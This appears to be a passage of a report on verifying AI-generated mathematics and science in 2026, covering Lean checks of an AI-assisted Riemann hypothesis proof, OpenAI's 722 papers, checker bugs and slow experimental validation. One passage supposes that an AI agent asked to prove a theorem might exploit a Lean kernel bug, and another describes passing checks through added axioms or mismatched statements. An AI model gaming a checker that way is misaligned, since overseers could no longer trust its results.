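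Code can also contain a correct statement of a famous theorem alongside a correct proof of something else. To rule this out, checkers write the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and a program compares it with the theorem actually proved. They also list the proof's axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so an author could prove a theorem immediately by adding its conclusion as an axiom. The guidelines therefore allow only Lean's standard axioms.

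*The Footprint Moved* describes how the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six different kernels accepted all 26 proofs, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. This was one website's audit of itself, so it can't show how common such errors are.

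### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Buzzard published the four tests on 12 November 2026. Eight days later the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859, because the zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The release also proved the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. It consisted of a four-page note, which did not contain the argument, and 175,187 Lean files totalling 17,374,215 lines. No version of the argument existed for human readers.

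Lean users immediately started rebuilding the files on their own machines. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof, a plain record of the logical steps. Andrew Sutherland, the editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and checked the result with an independently written kernel.

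The formal statement needed little new work, because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib. Volunteers wrote a file containing only this statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland added another safeguard, which Fukui describes. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers. Others had already proved these equivalences in Lean, so Sutherland could derive the inequalities from Alpöge's theorem. A mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would probably have prevented this derivation.

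Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the exported proof. The export contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checkers. On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

On 25 November a much shorter version appeared, which proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original's length. It passed checking by six kernels the next day. For comparison, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its rules date from 2018, when there was rarely a faster way to check a long proof.

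### OpenAI's 722 papers

A very different test of formal proof came on 6 October, six weeks before Alpöge's release, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased AI model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI said that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

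Reports differ on how many of these results Lean has checked. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said only that the company was sharing formal proofs of "many" results and would add more. Two days later, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had verified the main result of 162 papers, or 22%. DeMillo and Lipton use the same figure. But Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge of 9 October, says OpenAI reported 300 formalised main results among 719 papers, or 42%. By 12 November, Buzzard said that around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, and counted 290 theorems with code.

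OpenAI kept adding proofs, but the jump from 162 to 300 within about a day suggests that people were counting different things. The figure of 162 may originally have been a count of problems, since it is 44% of 372, close to the later percentages. Even Buzzard's two figures are slightly inconsistent, because 45% of 722 papers would be about 325.

By Buzzard's count, the code in about 38 of the 290 cases doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. That leaves about 250 results, roughly one for every three papers, in which Lean may have checked the main theorem. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically put these results through the four tests, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

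OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. This is what one would expect if formal proof works, but it is weak evidence. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that three papers picked at random would all lack it. The chance is higher if all three contained the same mistake. By 10 October another fourteen papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

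The papers also differ in how easy they are to check. One showed that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and an outsider soon repeated the check. Another paper, on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader who wants to verify it has to verify those as well.

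If an expert needs half a day to compare one formal statement with its paper, comparing all 290 would take one person about seven months, or twenty people about a week and a half. That is little work for a whole profession, but after five weeks nobody had done it. In contrast, dozens of people rebuilt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal proof therefore only moves the need for trust elsewhere. Anyone who relies on Lean also relies on the compiler that built its kernel and on the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who showed in 1984 that inspecting a program's code can't establish that it is safe, because the compiler may be corrupt. They also fear a "single point of collapse". In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction,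 so if one false result got into a shared library, people could use it to prove every other falsehood.

The objection gained some support in the summer of 2026. AI systems had become very good at finding flaws in software, and people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some were soundness bugs, which allow a false proof to pass. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeated arithmetic on whole numbers. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He added that Isabelle, a rival system, had also had soundness bugs.

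Running several checkers helps only if they fail in different ways. If two checkers each miss one false proof in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million, but if they miss the same ones, the second checker adds almost nothing. The Collatz case shows that Lean's checkers could miss the same false proof.

The worry was greater because AI systems now write many of the proofs, and an AI agent told to prove a theorem might look for a bug in the kernel instead. Joachim Breitner, who helps develop Lean, called this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Lean's developers still encouraged people to write more checkers, and by December there were 36. But Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proved never to accept a false theorem.

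Breitner's first attempt, which began on 30 July, was a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, doesn't have to justify each step, because a single proof covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the proof shows whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that mathematicians can interpret it as a collection of true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent.

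This also answers doubts about Lean's logic. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians are used to set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic, given some extra assumptions about very large sets. Breitner's proof covers the logic that con-leche actually checks.

A bug in the compiler could still make con-leche work incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to contain the same error.

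Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is a weakness because people had come to doubt that kernel. DeMillo and Lipton are right that the task of checking each checker never quite ends. But for a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass, Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people would all have had to wrongly accept it. This is much less likely than a mistake by two or three referees, who also depend on fallible software whenever a proof involves computation.

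Some of the other objections are weaker. DeMillo and Lipton write that people who accept a machine-checked paper must trust the AI model's reasoning, but the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it. They treat OpenAI's withdrawn papers as a sign that the whole automated process is unreliable, but Lean had never checked those papers. They also predicted that formal checking would never succeed for truly interesting theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample.

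The danger of a collapse is real but easier to deal with than they suggest. Lean records which theorems depend on which, and con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. When someone fixes a bug, users can quickly find which proofs no longer pass. Nobody can do that for the printed literature, where readers may go on citing a false lemma for years.

### What made a one-day check possible

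Most of the work behind the one-day check was done before the proof appeared. Experts had written and vetted the formal statement years earlier, for reasons unconnected with Alpöge. The comparison programs already existed, and Lean had begun shipping con-leche and con-ron on 15 October, five weeks before the release. If the proof had appeared in August, during the run of kernel bugs, the volunteers would have had no verified checker and more reason to hesitate.

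The proof was also complete and already in Lean, and its only direct dependency was Mathlib. Somebody has to translate an ordinary paper into Lean first, and this can take a while even with AI. Fukui, the psychiatrist who wrote the history of proof, spent months translating his own claimed solution to a problem about magic squares made of square numbers, but the work showed him where his argument failed. He had assumed that an algebraic expression that isn't a perfect square can never take a value that is one, but t² + 1 equals 1, a perfect square, when t is 0. Lean accepted the rest of the argument only after he stated the missing claim as an assumption, and he could then see that his sixty pages contained no proof of it.

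Translating proofs into Lean is becoming easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean, and links to instructions. Buzzard wrote in his introduction to Taylor's post that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

Dozens of people gave up their time and lent powerful computers because the Riemann hypothesis was famous and they badly wanted to know the answer. Fukui doubts that one can say whether they would have done the same for an unknown author. They almost certainly wouldn't for a minor theorem, though its code would usually be much smaller and one person with a laptop might be enough to check it.

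Few results meet all these conditions today. Fukui thinks such certification suits famous problems that mathematicians can state with an existing library, and that most mathematics is not like that. In an ordinary paper, the authors choose the formal statement themselves, often after finding the proof, so someone else has to read the statement carefully. The Formal Conjectures collection already contains Lean statements of many open problems, so experts can vet them before anyone offers a solution.

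The main obstacle is definitions. Mathlib has over 100,000, but whole areas of current research still lack the ones they need. AI can write new ones quickly, as Axiom's did for the finite simple groups, but people then have to check them, and a mistake in one affects every theorem that uses it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that calls to do it as fast as possible could cause lasting damage. If someone released a Lean proof of the Hodge conjecture tomorrow, the kernel might accept it within a day, but experts would first have to agree that more than 10,000 lines of definitions describe the right problem.

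## What is missing when a proof is checked but not understood?

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it. Levent Alpöge, who released the proof, had written in his note that he had not yet mastered the argument. A few days later, Kevin Buzzard said, "We don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

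How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, gave the best-known answer in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. The essay responded to a proposal by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to keep them apart from proved ones. Thurston thought the real question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. He didn't think formal checking was the main reason mathematics is reliable. He believed that people argued about the computer proof of the four-color theorem because they wanted a proof they could understand, and that few of them doubted the result.

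On this view, a correct proof that nobody can explain shows mathematicians that a statement is true but not why, so they can't tell whether the same method would work on a related problem. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, recommends Thurston's essay but thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof teaches him nothing. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood it.

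A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's release proved that form as well as the original hypothesis, so the test's answers are now guaranteed unconditionally, although nobody can yet explain the proof.

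### Is an unread proof pollution?

DeMillo and Lipton, criticizing OpenAI's 722 papers, argue that an unreadable proof is worth almost nothing. In their view, mathematicians have limited attention, and a proof becomes useful when people absorb it and can adapt its techniques to other problems. AI has made proofs very easy to produce, but absorbing one takes as long as ever. Releasing hundreds at once therefore makes the good work hard to find, and DeMillo and Lipton call this industrial pollution.

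Attention is limited, but it's less clear how much of it the release uses up. DeMillo and Lipton complain that OpenAI has turned mathematicians into unpaid content moderators, but they also insist that nobody has to read files that a company puts on a code-sharing site. Most mathematicians can ignore the papers. The release takes up the attention of those who were already working on one of the 372 problems, since they need to know whether somebody has solved it.

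Other people have volunteered to help with OpenAI's papers. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them and complete their citations. In November a committee of mathematicians launched MathHelm (2026), a site for discussing AI-generated papers. Starting such projects is much easier than rewriting hundreds of papers, but they show that some mathematicians think the papers deserve attention.

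The papers are harder to sort partly because some of their content is valuable. The number theorist Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls them "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong, but he also finds tremendous ideas in them. Readers therefore can't safely discard them all.

Huiberts (2026) points out in *This is normal bad work* that mathematics journals send back badly written papers, and that the ideas in them don't enter the canon until somebody explains them properly. She treats OpenAI's papers as ordinary bad work that fails ordinary standards. If those standards hold, such papers will mostly stay out of the literature, along with their good ideas.

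The next premise is that a proof nobody reads is of no use. DeMillo and Lipton say that a Lean certificate conveys one bit of information, verified or not. But the value of that bit depends on how much people doubted the result beforehand. Avigad and colleagues think that Anthropic's 13 million lines of formal proof on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions. The people already working on this found it more trouble to clean up the company's code than to write their own.

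OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, was valuable because the answer had been unknown. Avigad and colleagues describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it was correct. They also praise AI results that other mathematicians have since built on, such as OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry. AI-generated proofs can therefore lead to further work when somebody explains them.

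DeMillo and Lipton's boldest claim is that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They regard a proof more as a message that starts a conversation between people than as a certificate. That definition implies their conclusion, but it also has strange consequences. Kempe's false proof of the four-color theorem would count as a proof because people read it and believed it for eleven years, and a correct argument would not be a proof until somebody read it.

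A simpler view is that a good proof both establishes a result and explains it, and that the Lean files only establish it. DeMillo and Lipton nearly accept this view. They don't want to ban Lean proofs any more than they want to ban long, boring calculations, and they list Lean verification among the reasonable grounds for believing a theorem.

They also propose a practical test. The American Mathematical Society accepts any reasonable abstract for its meetings, so an AI company could send somebody to explain one theorem and take questions. This is a good test of understanding, and a machine-checked theorem could pass it. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The proof clearly drew attention easily, but very few theorems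 are as famous.

### What people learn by doubting

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, makes a narrower complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He borrows a philosopher's description of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who believes nothing until the argument compels belief. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but a human sceptic also learns from the exchange. Someone who doubts that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points will try to picture a third, and the failed attempt shows them why there can't be one. Someone who reads only Lean's certificate doesn't gain that understanding. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but describes his belief as basically an appeal to authority.

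Most people's belief in most theorems also rests on trust, since experts rely on one another in the way Hardwig described. For an ordinary theorem, that trust should lead back to somebody who has followed the argument, whereas for the Riemann proof it leads back to a computation that anybody can repeat. The computation is at least as good a reason to believe the theorem, but there is nobody who has followed the argument and can answer questions about it.

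On the day the proof was released, the Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that AI companies were putting technical validity above accountability and clarity. It added that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. Checks completed the next day largely answered that doubt, since they gave as much certainty as any long proof offers. But the complaint about responsibility stands, because mathematicians normally expect an author to answer for a paper, and a reader who wanted to know why a particular lemma was needed had nobody to ask.

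### Does an answer discourage other routes?

Terence Tao (2026), another Fields medallist, is more worried about how quick answers affect a subject. In a September post, he wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would undermine the open publication that lets others check results. DeMillo and Lipton report a related warning from Tao that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a problem by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating solutions.

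This happened before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He had already left academia and hoped a young mathematician would write up a proof, but he later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so. Thurston told a similar story in his 1994 essay. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field and warned students away from it, although he thought many good questions remained. His papers had given them results without passing on enough of his way of thinking.

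But mathematicians sometimes keep working on a theorem after it has been proved. DeMillo and Lipton mention the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. About half a century after its first proof, Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary one that mathematicians greatly admired. Whether people look for second proofs depends partly on what the profession rewards. In *Math 2.0*, slides for an October talk, Tao (2026) argued that solving problems was a good stand-in for deeper goals only while proofs were scarce.

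The computer scientist Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, replies that mathematicians can change what they reward. If somebody discovered how to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they lowered its price. Mathematicians can likewise decide that a bare proof is worth less than it used to be, and choose for themselves which questions to pursue. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for compelling explanations, much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs.

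This answer is good for the profession but helps individual mathematicians less. A young mathematician who spends two years explaining a machine's proof still has to persuade a hiring committee that those years counted. Until committees change their criteria, Tao's worry seems justified, at least for problems that aren't famous enough to attract volunteers.

### Five tasks and a debt

Fukui suggests that much of this argument comes from treating refereeing as one job. An editor who sends out a mathematics paper asks referees to do five things, and a kernel does one of them completely and part of another. The table applies his list to the Riemann proof.

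| Task | What the editor wants to know | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the argument have gaps? | Kernels accepted every step |
| Fidelity | Does it prove what it claims to prove? | People had vetted the statement in advance, and programs matched the proof to it |
| Significance | Does the result matter? | Nobody needed a referee to say so |
| Understanding | Can others read it and use it? | Mathematicians were still working on this |
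| Credit | Who deserves the recognition? | Unclear, since Alpöge says that Claude proposed a decisive step |

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. Mathematicians can establish the truth without closing this gap, but they need to close it to use the method elsewhere. The proof relies on a long chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and unless people understand why that length works, they can't judge where else the method might succeed. Fukui adds that even an excellent AI-written explanation wouldn't close the gap by itself, because people would still have to learn to use the ideas.

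Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further and argues that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know and so can't just ask for it. Miller's test supports this argument. It gained its guarantee without anyone understanding Alpöge's proof, but Miller had to understand the hypothesis well enough to see what it would guarantee.

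A certificate also makes it easier to gain the missing understanding. People who studied Mochizuki's papers risked spending years on an argument with a hole in it. Fukui points out that readers of Alpöge's proof can start from a theorem they know to be true and concentrate on why it works. By contrast, a rival proof also appeared online on the day of the release, in a 940-page draft written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that people who examined the draft with AI models were pointing out problems within hours.

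### Explaining the Riemann proof

Work on an explanation began immediately. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's new results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow ranked as the most digested because it had a version for human readers as well as one in Lean. The Riemann proof ranked last. Torres reports that its written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

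An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and identifies the hard part, which establishes an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The rest uses fairly well-understood methods to show that a zero in the wrong place would contradict that limit. Lean has also checked the rest separately, taking the limit as an assumption.

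The early accounts for human readers explain the second part much better than the first. The number theorist Rubinstein (2026) wrote the guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with the help of several AI systems, posting 164 pages on 21 November and expanding it to 265 the next day. The guide reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation that also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

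The Lean code became shorter much faster than it became clearer. Luke Sernau wrote the shortened version of 25 November with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude. Rubinstein notes that there is also an edition designed to be readable, which is about four times as long. Fukui quotes a warning from the release that no mathematician had read the whole proof. Still, the rewrite gave people a more manageable argument to work from.

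*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), which appeared before the end of November, goes well beyond the partial guides. It follows Sernau's arrangement, runs to more than 550 pages and aims to give the whole argument using only the existing mathematical literature, without referring to the Lean code. But the Lean certificate doesn't cover Liu's text, so somebody has to read all those pages or formalise them separately. A mistake in the text would make the explanation wrong without invalidating the theorem.

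On 24 November, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals. It was still a proposal when Fukui described it a few days later. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

### Verification before understanding

People verified the Riemann proof within a day, but understanding it is taking much longer. The four-color theorem had a milder version of this gap, since Appel and Haken at least understood the strategy of their own proof. Mathematicians verified Perelman's work by coming to understand it, so they did both at more or less the same time. Someone used to that process may mistake a missing explanation for unfinished verification.

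When a result has no formal proof, people still have to understand it to verify it. In mid-November, more than half of OpenAI's papers had no formal proof. Poor writing directly slows the verification of these papers, because a referee needs longer to check a badly explained argument. Volunteers who rewrite one of these papers have to work out whether each step is right, and may well be the first people to check it.

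## What sets the pace when only experiments can settle a claim?

A kernel can certify a theorem because the file contains everything needed to check it. But to find out whether a protein binds to a certain receptor, or a drug slows a lung disease, somebody has to measure what happens in a test tube or a patient. A program can check the arithmetic behind the measurement and simulate the protein, but people trust a simulation only as far as earlier experiments have confirmed it. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an AI model for redesigning proteins, acknowledges that computer-only tests of such models are "often of limited value", because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

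Chance alone can produce a convincing experimental result. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* points out that experimental science has no equivalent of formal proof and relies instead on careful statistics, randomised experiments and preregistration, in which researchers announce their analysis before they see the data. The essay warns about thousands of AI agents searching the same public dataset. If 1,000 agents each test a false idea with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will report a discovery. One remedy is to keep some of the data private and use it only to check the agents' findings. That check could take minutes, but it works only for questions that existing data can answer.

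### From hours to years

The quickest experiments run entirely on computers, as many in AI research do. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one system that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that even here, AI produces plausible results faster than it can show that they are correct.

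When AI designs a protein, testing it in the laboratory can take longer than designing it. A binder is a small protein that latches onto a target protein, as many medicines do, and designing one used to take a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed binders in sessions of 24 or 48 hours by operating specialised design software. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful binder.

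Nobody could have skipped the testing. On TNFα, a difficult target that matters for treating inflammation, the less capable of the two models succeeded and the more capable one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. For a sixteenth target, even laboratory testing was inconclusive, because the protein clumped and stuck to other things.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described a different approach. The general-purpose model GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of binders by reasoning and writing code, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs bound, or about 11%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough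 because laboratories can differ in what they count as binding. On a computer-only benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but that result had not yet been tested in the laboratory.

Finding out what a molecule does is harder than finding out whether it sticks to something. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, much like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, started from a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and ended with 19 reports for people to review.

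This removed an obstacle. Such databases double in size every four years, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, and spotting something odd in them used to require an expert. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that Anthropic hopes searches like this will cut weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. But people did the laboratory work, and found that the virus copies the repeats into a set of short RNA molecules. They had not shown that the enzyme was active, and did not yet know what the RNAs act on or what a neighbouring gene does. The summary of Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown after a revision on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement.

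Five weeks is very little time to settle a claim that depends on experiments. Biologists noticed CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not show until 2007 that the repeats protect bacteria from viruses. Today's methods are much faster, but researchers still have to finish each experiment before they can decide on the next one.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already worked for four years on the enzyme system that Claude reportedly discovered, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026). When two groups find the same thing separately, each finding helps to confirm the other. But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude,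 and he suspects that this helped Claude find the system. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. If Mestre is right, the agreement between the two findings confirms much less than it seems to.

Drugs take the longest to test. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The company says this took about 18 months and produced a candidate by early 2021. Early safety trials came next, then a 12-week trial in 71 patients, published in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This was encouraging, but the trial had four groups, so each average came from fewer than 20 people.

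Insilico announced that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators normally require before approval, received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would make about nine years from candidate to approval. Even if AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, patients would get it at most 18 months sooner. The disease worsens over months, and the main trials of existing treatments followed each patient for about a year. After approval, doctors would still have to learn how well the drug works in ordinary use.

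AI could save much more time by choosing better drugs. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and each failure takes up years and patients that could have gone to testing another drug. Rentosertib can't settle whether AI chooses better drugs, because one success or failure is weak evidence about a method.

### The 2023 dispute over new materials

The best-known case of AI producing results faster than experiments can check them began on 29 November 2023, when *Nature* published two papers on materials. In the first, Google DeepMind used its AI system GNoME to predict 2.2 million crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. DeepMind described the predictions as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

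The second paper, from Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley, described the A-Lab, where robots mixed powders and heated them in furnaces. Software chose the recipes and interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. The group reported that in 17 days the A-Lab attempted 58 new compounds and made 41. At that pace, trying all 380,000 of GNoME's candidates would take about 300 years.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the A-Lab's results within days. In January 2024 he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues posted a full re-analysis, which *PRX Energy* published that March. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. It had also overlooked disorder, in which similar elements share positions in the crystal at random. Such disorder is common, but the predictions gave every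 element its own position. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Ceder accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In April 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined a sample of GNoME's predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. This criticism is weaker than the one made of the A-Lab, because Cheetham and Seshadri showed that a structure calculated to be stable may be far from a useful material, but not that the predicted structures were unstable.

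The published correction of the A-Lab's claims took about four months, which is fast by the standards of science. This speed was possible because the group had released its X-ray data, so the critics didn't need to make anything themselves. Specialists still had to examine the products one by one, which took longer than the 17 days the robots had taken to make them.

The same mistake seems to have happened again. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers presented MatterGen, an AI model that proposes materials with requested properties, and reported that a laboratory had made one of them. Later that year the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound first described in 1972 and included in the model's training data. In both cases the robots or chemists had made a real material, and the error was in identifying it.

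### What better ranking is worth

Laboratories can test only a few of the ideas that AI can generate, so their choice matters a great deal. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, and a laboratory can run 100 tests. The test detects 80% of true hypotheses (its power) and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones (its false-positive rate).

If the laboratory picks at random, its 100 tests will include about 5 true hypotheses and 95 false ones. It will confirm 4 of the true ones (80% of 5) and wrongly confirm nearly 5 of the false ones (5% of 95). More than half of the hypotheses it confirms will therefore be false, although nobody has made a mistake. The table compares this with other ways of using the laboratory.

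| | Tests | True hypotheses tested | Correctly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed | Share of confirmations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 46% |
| Random choice after AI adds 4,000 false hypotheses | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| Ranking that puts 25 true hypotheses in the top 100 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 3.8 | 84% |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |
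| No choice, ten times the capacity | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |

Ten times the testing capacity yields ten times as many correct results, but a confirmed hypothesis is no more likely to be true than before. Better ranking increases both the number of correct results and the chance that a confirmed hypothesis is true. If the laboratory chose hypotheses at random, it would need 500 tests to match the 20 correct results in the third row, and it would also get about 24 wrong ones.

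Repeating positive tests is another easy way to improve accuracy. A laboratory that picks hypotheses at random could test 92 of them and use its last eight tests to repeat the positive results. It would end up with about three correct confirmations instead of four, but 93% of its confirmations would be correct. This assumes the errors are independent. Repeating the A-Lab's X-ray analysis with the same software would have given the same wrong answers.

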